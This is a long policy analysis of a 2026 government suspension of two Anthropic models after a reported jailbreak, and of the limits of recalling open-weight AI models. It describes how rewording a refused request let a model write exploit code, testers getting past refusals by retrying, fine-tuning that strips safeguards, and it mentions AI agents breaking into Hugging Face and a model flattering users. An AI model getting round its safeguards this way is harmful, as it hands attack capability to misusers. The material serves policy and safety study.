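On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

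Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The export control bureau uses it to tell one company privately that a particular transaction needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Formally, Lutnick required an export licence, which Anthropic could have applied for, and did not order a shutdown. But US export law also counts some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company in Ohio releases controlled technology to a French engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France. The licence requirement therefore covered foreigners in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, but not permanent residents.

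Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Total Recall*, from the research firm Forrester, argues that a company with citizenship records could have blocked only foreign users. It adds that the cloud platforms and the companies building on the model would have had to do the same, which is much harder. An order to check every user's passport would also have done lasting harm to privacy.

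### What each side said

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating the public model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw. In his view, a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious, and Anthropic itself had lobbied for regulators to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon.

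The White House also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. On the day of the order, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases of advanced models. It later tested other models on the weaknesses in Amazon's report and said that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find them. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one weakness, and Anthropic said that every model it tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

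Neither of Anthropic's two main statements mentions a request to withdraw the model voluntarily. However, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that there were such requests and that Amodei resisted them.

### Who else has seen the evidence

Much of the public record comes from Anthropic. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which contained no technical findings, and reporters saw the two letters that followed. Amazon's report does not appear to be public.

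Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), she found the bypass easy to carry out, but it did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities, and the researchers had to manually turn the model's answers into test scripts. She accepted that attackers could use the same method, but argued that finding and repairing flaws is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders.

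About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models, including open-source ones, could do similar work. Their agreement makes Anthropic's claim more credible, though most of them had probably not read Amazon's report. An unnamed official complained to reporters that Moussouris was a "radical Democrat". Moussouris's politics have no bearing on whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, and the government could have checked that and published the result.

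Kessler told the committee that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI does not appear to have published anything on this case.

### Whether Fable 5 was defective

The three possible definitions of a defective model give different answers here. If a model is defective when it departs from its developer's stated safeguards, the case is borderline. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the task was described differently, so a safeguard failed. But Anthropic had told customers to expect narrow jailbreaks. Its classifiers also deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says that Amazon's technique bypassed only that margin.

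Neither side produced figures on how much the technique helped attackers and defenders, so its risks could not be weighed against its benefits. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Fable 5 was not defective under the marginal-risk test.

The government's worry makes most sense as a concern about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it might pose the kind of national security risk that would prompt intervention with other technologies. A narrow bypass three days after release is weak evidence that a wider one exists, because every advanced model has narrow jailbreaks. Testers could have looked for stronger evidence by trying variations of the technique on harder tasks.

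A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't obviously justify controls on Mythos 5, whose users already faced fewer safeguards. The suspicion about China would explain those controls better, but the government has not published evidence for that suspicion.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence. In the letter, posted by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether the ability was unique to one model, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. Ted Lieu, one of the four, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

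### Scoring a jailbreak

When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which software companies use to decide which flaws to fix first. The table's last column is a rough estimate for Amazon's technique, based on the public accounts.

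| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts abilities they can't get from existing tools | Zero, if other models can do the same |
| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | Low to middling |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little effort or skill with AI models to turn the technique into an attack | Middling, since the prompt was simple but the scripts took manual work |
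| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High, once newspapers had described it |

In the fuller draft that followed, Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

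A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is level 0 regardless of the other criteria, such as how easy or well known it is. Amazon's technique would be level 0 by Anthropic's account, but could reach a much higher level if it had found weaknesses that no other model could find. The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute, but it would have narrowed it to whether the technique found such weaknesses, which testers can determine.

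Anthropic measures the gain from a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is sensible for old flaws, but like any marginal-risk test, the scale has the weakness that a rival's careless release lowers the score.

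CNAS, writing four days before Anthropic published its criteria, proposed a different set:

- Universality is how many kinds of forbidden request the jailbreak works on.
- Depth is whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and automated tasks.
- Unlocks are how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

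None of these can end the assessment by itself. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. That seems better than letting the developer judge the capability gain, since it would benefit greatly from a finding of zero.

Anthropic also opened a channel for anyone to report a suspected cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel for not requiring researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement, but notes that it pays nothing and doesn't cover other dangers, such as biological weapons.

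### Whether the government had the power

Export law is a strained basis for the order because users of a hosted model never receive a copy of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

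Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to all foreigners. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis, but calls the requirement's worldwide reach unprecedented.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes a possible government reply. Access to a model could amount to handing over the technology, because someone who sends it enough questions can train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. But export rules on transfers to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By that comparison, the mere possibility of distillation should not make access a transfer of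 the technology either.

Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, which he wrote three days after the order, before the letter was public. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. He distinguished three things the government might control. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees, possibly including the people needed for the repair. Dangerous answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items. Controlling all access to the running model is the hardest to justify, and the justification depends on how badly the safeguards had failed.

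He also discussed the order alongside the government's other disputes with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, but Sacks denied that it was connected to those disputes. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Under a separate arrangement, however, it reviewed OpenAI's next models before their wider release.

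The courts never decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, telling the court that losing the model threatened its survival. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that the company dropped the case after access returned. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences, but Kessler said the bureau doesn't need their approval for letters like this one. He told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", so it could act the same way again.

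### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

If 1% of attempts still got through, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It has not said how many prompts it tested or, more importantly, how well the classifier handles new wordings of the request.

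The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't published the rate. After the model came back, some users said it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted repair would only weaken the model for defenders, and the false alarms partly support her prediction.

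Outsiders can cheaply measure how often the classifier blocks harmless requests. Before the suspension, an anonymous tester, seconds0, put harmless exam questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to see how many Fable 5 blocked. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which reports the test, warns that Anthropic could change the classifier at any time without changing the model.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. The only public account of the result is Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". An outside body did the testing, but the public cannot see what it tried or for how long. The quote also seems to cover the old safeguards. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered too weak to leave in place, though they may have reached that view only after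 the order.

### Coming back in two stages

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, or to its own foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous version, but Anthropic knew who was using it, and many of those users defended important systems.

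Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Many foreign partners who had used Mythos 5 were still waiting for access, because Anthropic was restoring it first to approved American organisations.

Lutnick gave his reasons in a letter that Reuters saw. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

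When the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, it published the design changes and the work that each aircraft needed. The Commerce Department published no such conditions, so another developer can't tell what it would have to do to get a suspended model back on the market. Some of Anthropic's promises also have little to do with Amazon's technique. A company will agree to a great deal to get its main product back on sale, so a regulator with this power should have to tie its conditions to the hazard.

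Customers lost less than they might have because Anthropic's other models kept working and, in Forrester's view, most businesses had not yet built anything important on the three-day-old models. The same order a year after release would have done far more damage.

### Reactions abroad

The order cut off allied governments as well as adversaries. Some allies were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. British and European political leaders publicly worried about relying on American technology just before a G7 summit in France. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister running for president, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". These were mostly political comments rather than formal protests.

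A week before the order, the White House issued a memorandum to prevent companies from switching off AI systems that American forces depend on. Allied governments now have the same reason to want that protection, and might seek it by developing their own models or running ones they can download.

### The case for acting fast

Some critics of the June order accept that a government may have to act before it has all the facts. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the argument for the government. If officials believe a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious move is to suspend access first and settle the technical questions later. If the model had been giving anyone the full abilities of Mythos, each day of delay could have allowed attacks that nobody could undo.

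That argument justifies the first few days of a suspension better than the rest. Rasser, who works at a think tank on technology and national security, wants Congress to create an agency with a limited emergency power. The agency would review a credible threat within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish a written finding within 30 days, and the order would lapse if it missed its deadlines. The burden of proof would stay with the government. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat to national security would trigger an emergency order.

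Three days is not long enough to evaluate a whole model, but Rasser argues that the agency would only have to check one claim against tests it had run before release. Amazon's report would have suited this kind of check well, since testers could have given the same software to several models and compared the results. If the 72 hours had begun with the letter of 12 June, the agency's answer would have been due on the evening of Monday 15 June.

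The agency would need staff who can run such a test on a weekend. Rasser, who would build the agency on CAISI, says CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total funding since 2024. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.

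## Copies that cannot be retrieved

The June 2026 shutdown took only hours because both Claude models ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A recall is much harder once copies exist elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. In April 2025 the company reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. In August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and people were soon downloading them from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If someone found a serious hazard in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could take down its own page and ask people to stop using the model, but could do little else.

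A developer can lose control of a model in several ways, and the recall procedure breaks down at a different step in each.

### Downloaded weights

A car maker begins a recall with a list of vehicle identification numbers. A developer that has published a model's weights has at best a count of downloads, which is a poor measure of how widely the model is used. One company may download the file once and run it for thousands of staff, while another's test software downloads it again every night. The developer doesn't know how many copies there are, so it can't calculate a completion rate. Even if most holders cooperate, it can't carry out the last step of a recall, which is checking that the fix reached every copy.

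Many holders would cooperate. A hospital running Model M on its own servers would probably read the developer's safety notice and install the repaired version. A criminal who received the same notice would have no reason to replace a model that writes attack code with one that refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the host of a closed model can send a fix to every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that anyone will adopt it. The best remedy for the hosted version of M was a filter in front of it, but anyone who has the weights can run M without the filter.

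An authority would also struggle to make people stop using a defective model. A law could forbid running any model the authority had declared defective, much as an airworthiness directive binds aircraft operators. But unlike the FAA, an AI authority wouldn't know who most of the operators were. It might know about the cloud companies and some large firms, but not about someone running a copy at home.

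### Altered copies

Holders often change a model after they download it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's contracts. They may quantise it, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that about two fifths of downloads on Hugging Face go to modified models: 21% to fine-tuned models, 16% to models whose general training someone has continued, and 4% to quantised ones.

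An authority that wanted to recall these models would first have to decide which were defective. A version of M fine-tuned on contracts might have the same weakness as the original, or a worse one, because even harmless training data can erode a model's safeguards by accident, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Another company might have repaired the weakness in its own version. The authority could presume that every descendant has the original's defect until its maker shows otherwise. This seems fair to a company that sells a product built on M, since it can test its own version in a day or two.

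That presumption would do little about people who alter a model to remove its safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found thousands of these altered models on Hugging Face. Other people compress them and copy them to new accounts and websites, so they remain available whatever happens to the original. Few people need the skill to remove safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can do it and republish the model for ordinary users to download and run.

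It is also unclear who should receive the order. Under the guidance for the EU's Code of Practice, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An order to M's original developer would not bind that company. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible when someone has modified a model for harmful purposes.

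### Stolen weights

A developer can't begin a recall until it knows its model has been stolen, and even then the thief may be a foreign intelligence service that no court can reach.

A stolen model could also be easier to misuse than one its developer chose to publish. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has some reason to build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A developer that plans to keep the weights on its own servers can rely instead on classifiers, monitoring and account bans, none of which apply to a stolen copy.

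If someone steals a model, shutting down the hosted version would not affect the thief and could make things worse, because security staff may need the model to find weaknesses before the thief does. A theft calls for warnings to likely targets and continued access for defenders, which is nearly the opposite of a recall.

### Models trained on another model's answers

A model trained on another model's answers, a process called distillation, can imitate some of the original's abilities without containing any of its weights.

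The main difficulty is establishing that the distilled model is the same product as the original. The FAA has to find that a hazard is likely to exist in other products of the same type design, but a distilled model has a different maker and may have a different design. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights, but these would probably be of little use here because a distilled model's weights need not resemble the original's.

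A model distilled from a released model M might not be vulnerable to the jailbreak that works on M. It might also answer, without a jailbreak, requests that M refuses, if its maker trained it only on M's useful answers and left out the refusals. It is probably sensible to treat the distilled model as a new product and test it separately. Shutting down M would prevent further distillation, but it would only be a withdrawal, because existing imitations could remain in use.

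### Answers, code and actions

A recall removes a product but does not undo the product's effects. Someone who learned from M how to break into a particular system will still know how after M is shut down.

Shutting down a model also does not remove the risk from flaws it has already found in other people's software. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that by late May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws found in open-source projects by Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, and the projects had patched 97 of them. Criminals with a list like that could exploit each flaw until the software's maintainers fixed it, even if the model was no longer running.

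A faulty model may also have written insecure code that customers have since installed. The developer can warn them only if it still knows who received the code. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days should therefore pause deletion for the affected requests as soon as it suspects such a fault.

AI agents also take actions, such as sending messages, changing settings and copying files. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, correcting the agents could not undo the break-in. A law could require developers in such cases to list the systems their agents had entered and notify the owners, which would help the owners more than a high recall completion rate.

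### The share of use that a recall stops

Earlier, M's repair missed customers on pinned versions and cloud platforms, but a company could still reach those copies. When some copies are beyond reach, the share of use that a recall stops is

share stopped = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …

where s is each channel's share of use and c is its completion rate. Suppose that M's developer had also published the weights, and that of 10 million requests a day, 9 million go to the hosted version and 1 million to downloaded copies. The developer shuts down the hosted version completely and reaches none of the downloaded copies. The recall stops 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90% of use, which is better than almost any car recall.

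For misuse, s has to be each channel's share of misuse. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million requests are serious misuse, and that 950 of them go to downloaded copies because misusers prefer a copy that nobody monitors. The recall then stops 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 5% of misuse. It blocks 50 harmful requests and almost 9 million harmless ones, or about 180,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. The 5% is an overestimate if some of the people behind those 50 requests download the weights instead. If all of them do, the recall stops no deliberate misuse.

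These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because downloaded copies send nothing back. If misusers were spread across the channels in the same way as everyone else, the recall would stop 90% of misuse too, at least until they switched channels. The split may be less extreme than 95 to 5 for the largest models, because they need a lot of computing power and expertise to run. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But if a developer reports a 90% completion rate and nothing else, the authority learns almost nothing about misuse.

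A recall can still be worthwhile if the hazard is to ordinary users. If M gave people wrong drug doses, the patients at risk would be spread across the channels much like its other users, so stopping 90% of use would prevent most of the harm.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, an AI company, stopped offering a widely used open-weight model, possibly in an attempt to take it back. The model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, dates from 2022 and makes pictures from written descriptions. Runway hosted the weights on Hugging Face, where RunwayML's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had about 11,100 likes on 23 July 2024. The page disappeared in August, and another user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, told people to use something else in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*. Runway does not appear to have explained the removal publicly.

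An earlier attempt to get the page removed arose from a dispute over rights. According to *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the site, Hugging Face's staff did not know what Runway had agreed with Stability AI, another company involved. They flagged the model as having disputed rights and waited for a formal legal request. The model was still on the site in July 2024.

Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared quickly after Runway removed the model. At about the same time as the removal, hyliu uploaded a 15.2-gigabyte archive of the company's files as *sd1.5backup*. In July 2025, aki0327 complained in *License Agreement Error* that the original page returned an error, and someone pointed to another Hugging Face page with the same content. A month later, DeepInfra, a company that runs models for customers, still listed the model on its *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* page. In the summer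 of 2026, Hugging Face still had flishh's mirror of the original and ZXC172's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, which ZXC172 called an "archival re-upload".

This was a weak test of a safety recall. Runway had announced no hazard, so Hugging Face had no safety reason to remove the copies, and the people who made them may have wanted their old software to keep working. Still, taking down the official page, which is all a developer can do alone, delayed a determined user by only a few minutes.

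If Hugging Face knew of a hazard, it could calculate a fingerprint of the original file and delete every file that matched. This would catch exact copies but miss fine-tuned versions, as well as compressed archives like hyliu's unless staff unpacked them. Casper and colleagues note that hosting platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

Removal is still a significant barrier to many casual misusers, who may not look beyond the best-known websites, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. Removal would be worth the effort for a hazard like that, even if it stopped only casual users.

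### Reaching some of the copies

A developer can make warnings more useful by collecting contact details before people download a model. Hugging Face lets developers require people to request access first, so a developer could later send a safety notice to everyone on the list. The list would be the closest equivalent to a car maker's registration records. Like those records, it would go out of date, and it wouldn't include anyone who got the model from a mirror. Registration also takes away some of the privacy that attracts people to open weights.

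**Duties on cloud providers** could reach people who need rented computers to run a large model. Researchers have proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who train advanced models, and Ansari discusses extending this to customers who run them. Training involves long jobs from a few large, identifiable customers, whereas running a model can involve huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. A cloud company that offers M as a ready-made service knows which model is running. A company that only rents out machines would have to inspect its customers' work to know this, which raises a much bigger privacy problem.

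The table divides the 1 million requests to downloaded copies of M between rented computers and the holders' own machines. The figures are again invented, and cloud companies are assumed to stop 80% of what runs on their computers.

| Where M runs | Share of all use | Share of misuse | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 90% | 5% | 100% |
| Rented cloud computers | 8% | 45% | 80% |
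| Holder's own hardware | 2% | 50% | 0% |
| **Stopped in total** | **96.4%** | **41%** | |

Cooperation from cloud companies raises the completion rate for ordinary use only slightly, from 90% to 96.4%, but it raises the share of misuse stopped from 5% to 41%. If half of the misusers who lose access find another copy, that share falls to about 20%. This is still four times what the developer can achieve alone, so cooperation seems the most promising measure available after release. It would work less well if misusers could rent computers in countries that don't require cloud companies to cooperate.

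Traceable weights help an authority find copies but do not stop them. Casper and colleagues point out that users can disable watermarks that software adds while a model writes its answers. Developers can also build a signal into the weights, for example by training the model to respond in a unique way to a particular prompt. An official could then test a suspicious service for a version of M. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat these methods with some effort, so a missing watermark would not rule out M. The method works best on companies that use a recalled model without knowing it or hope that nobody will check.

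Safeguards that survive fine-tuning would reduce the need for a recall, but results so far are mostly disappointing. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the underlying abilities in place. According to a 2023 study quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), this training mostly adds a thin layer over those abilities, so a little more training can bring them back.

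Researchers often claim that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same defences, even the best withstand only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. They add that an attack of thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods meant to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge.

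A better approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Models trained this way resist fine-tuning much more strongly. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out material related to biological weapons with less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, although the filtering also discarded many harmless documents. But the filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Casper and colleagues also cite OpenAI researchers who found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

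Filtering the training data would probably do little to make Model M safer. Its dangerous skill is finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and security staff need much the same skill to fix those weaknesses. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities that may be too closely tied to useful ones for filtering to separate. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't fix a model whose weights are already public.

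A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged technical safeguards for open-weight models immature overall. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise describes safeguards inside the model as promising but early-stage, and recommends that developers who publish weights fund more research on them.

### How soon comparable open models appear

Even if a developer controlled every copy of its model, a recall would become less useful as other companies published similar models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, and the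 organisation's earlier estimate was three months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed for hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

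Price was not an obstacle to using the open models, and safeguards were only a minor one. A long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a short task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

These estimates may be too low or too high. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, four months would become nearly eight. But the post notes that private testers often reach open models through other companies' servers, which may run them badly and exaggerate the gap. AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated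 the lag on hacking. It also warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April.

If comparable open weights appear L months after a model's release, a recall t months after release delays misuse by at most L − t months. With a four-month lag, the maximum delay is almost four months for a recall in the first week and one month for a recall after three months. Even a preliminary evaluation that met the American vehicle regulator's 120-day target would use up the whole four months.

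A short delay can still be useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Shutting M down completely would also take it away from defenders, so they would lose part of the benefit of the delay. An allowlist that kept M available to approved security staff would make better use of that time.

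In June 2026 Krikorian argued that the order against Anthropic could provide "friction and time" but not safety, because Chinese companies had released comparable models, including GLM-5.2, that same week. He conceded that these releases didn't prove the Chinese models were as good as Mythos. AISI's tests a month later suggest that "comparable" was too strong, since GLM-5.2 matched Claude models from the previous November and February. The order may therefore have kept some abilities out of reach, but probably for months rather than years.

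### What open-weight advocates argue

The people who defend open weights have a strong case, and part of it is that recall is the wrong goal.

Defenders of open weights argue first from marginal risk. If a criminal can already get the same help from another model or a search engine, withholding one more set of weights protects nobody. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent fine-tuning either, since many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than $0.20. On this view, a law that restricts downloads blocks only one way to get a model with weakened safeguards.

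Openness also makes hazards easier to find. With access to the weights, outside researchers can study a model's internal workings and test its behavior after fine-tuning, which they can't do fully through a website. They can also check a developer's claims. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but uses them for some of its own safety research. In a recall, this access would improve the steps that come before the remedy. The public can't examine the evidence about Claude Fable 5's jailbreak, but if the model's weights had been public, anyone with the right equipment could have repeated Amazon's tests.

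Open weights also protect people from arbitrary shutdowns. A hospital or foreign ministry that runs a model on its own computers doesn't lose it when a company in California is ordered to withdraw it, and the developer can't replace the model without warning, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Krikorian objects that the government switched off Fable 5 without a published threshold, written reasons or an independent check. He also argues that openness favours defenders, who are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. The Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release with the help of Mythos Preview. Open weights can also keep patients' records inside a hospital, support languages that large companies neglect, and let small firms compete.

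Tse and colleagues accept most of these benefits. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, wrote their framework with Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation. Z.ai has a direct interest in these benefits because it makes GLM-5.2, and it had published no safety framework by December 2025.

### Moving the decision to before release

A downloaded model is protected from justified shutdowns as well as arbitrary ones. If it turns out to help people make biological weapons, the authorities can't switch off either a hospital's copy or a terrorist's. Krikorian's demands for a threshold, reasons and an appeal would improve the rules for hosted models, but they wouldn't make it possible to switch off downloaded ones.

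The marginal-risk argument also weakens when developers apply it repeatedly. Each new model may add only a little to what earlier ones could do, but Tse and colleagues warn that many small increases can add up to a large one. They also report that most assessments still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives. Customers can fine-tune some hosted models too, but the company can screen their training data, close their accounts or stop offering the service. These controls are imperfect, but a developer has none of them over a model whose weights it has published.

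In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht warns that governments will ignore advocates of open models if they have no answer on security. The US government let Fable 5 return because a classifier blocked the jailbreak, and Leicht points out that this approach can never work for open models. He also worries about officials gaining too much control over AI, and suggests that advocates support research on separating dangerous abilities from useful ones. Tse and colleagues describe an early version of this separation, in which a developer trains certain abilities into a separate part of the model and leaves that part out of the published file. Researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale.

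Until something like that works, the most important decision about an open-weight model has to come before its release. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk. A model is green if even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk, and its developer can publish the weights. The developer restricts or stages access to a yellow model and suspends the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after publication, nobody can reverse the release, so their framework offers only measures across the wider ecosystem, such as those on hosting sites and cloud platforms.

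They also recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A dangerous ability that a company could manage with monitoring and account bans in a hosted model may be too dangerous to release in an open-weight one. A developer should judge a model by what a well-resourced person could make it do after fine-tuning, even if it behaves safely on the day of release.

Staged access keeps a recall possible until the weights are published. A developer can first give the model to a few testers, then offer it as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if it finds no serious problems. While the model is hosted, the developer can study the logs, fix jailbreaks and shut the model down. Casper and colleagues add that the developer can let outsiders fine-tune the hosted model and watch what they do with it. People with harmful aims may wait for the weights, so a hosted stage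 without serious incidents is weak evidence that publication will be safe.

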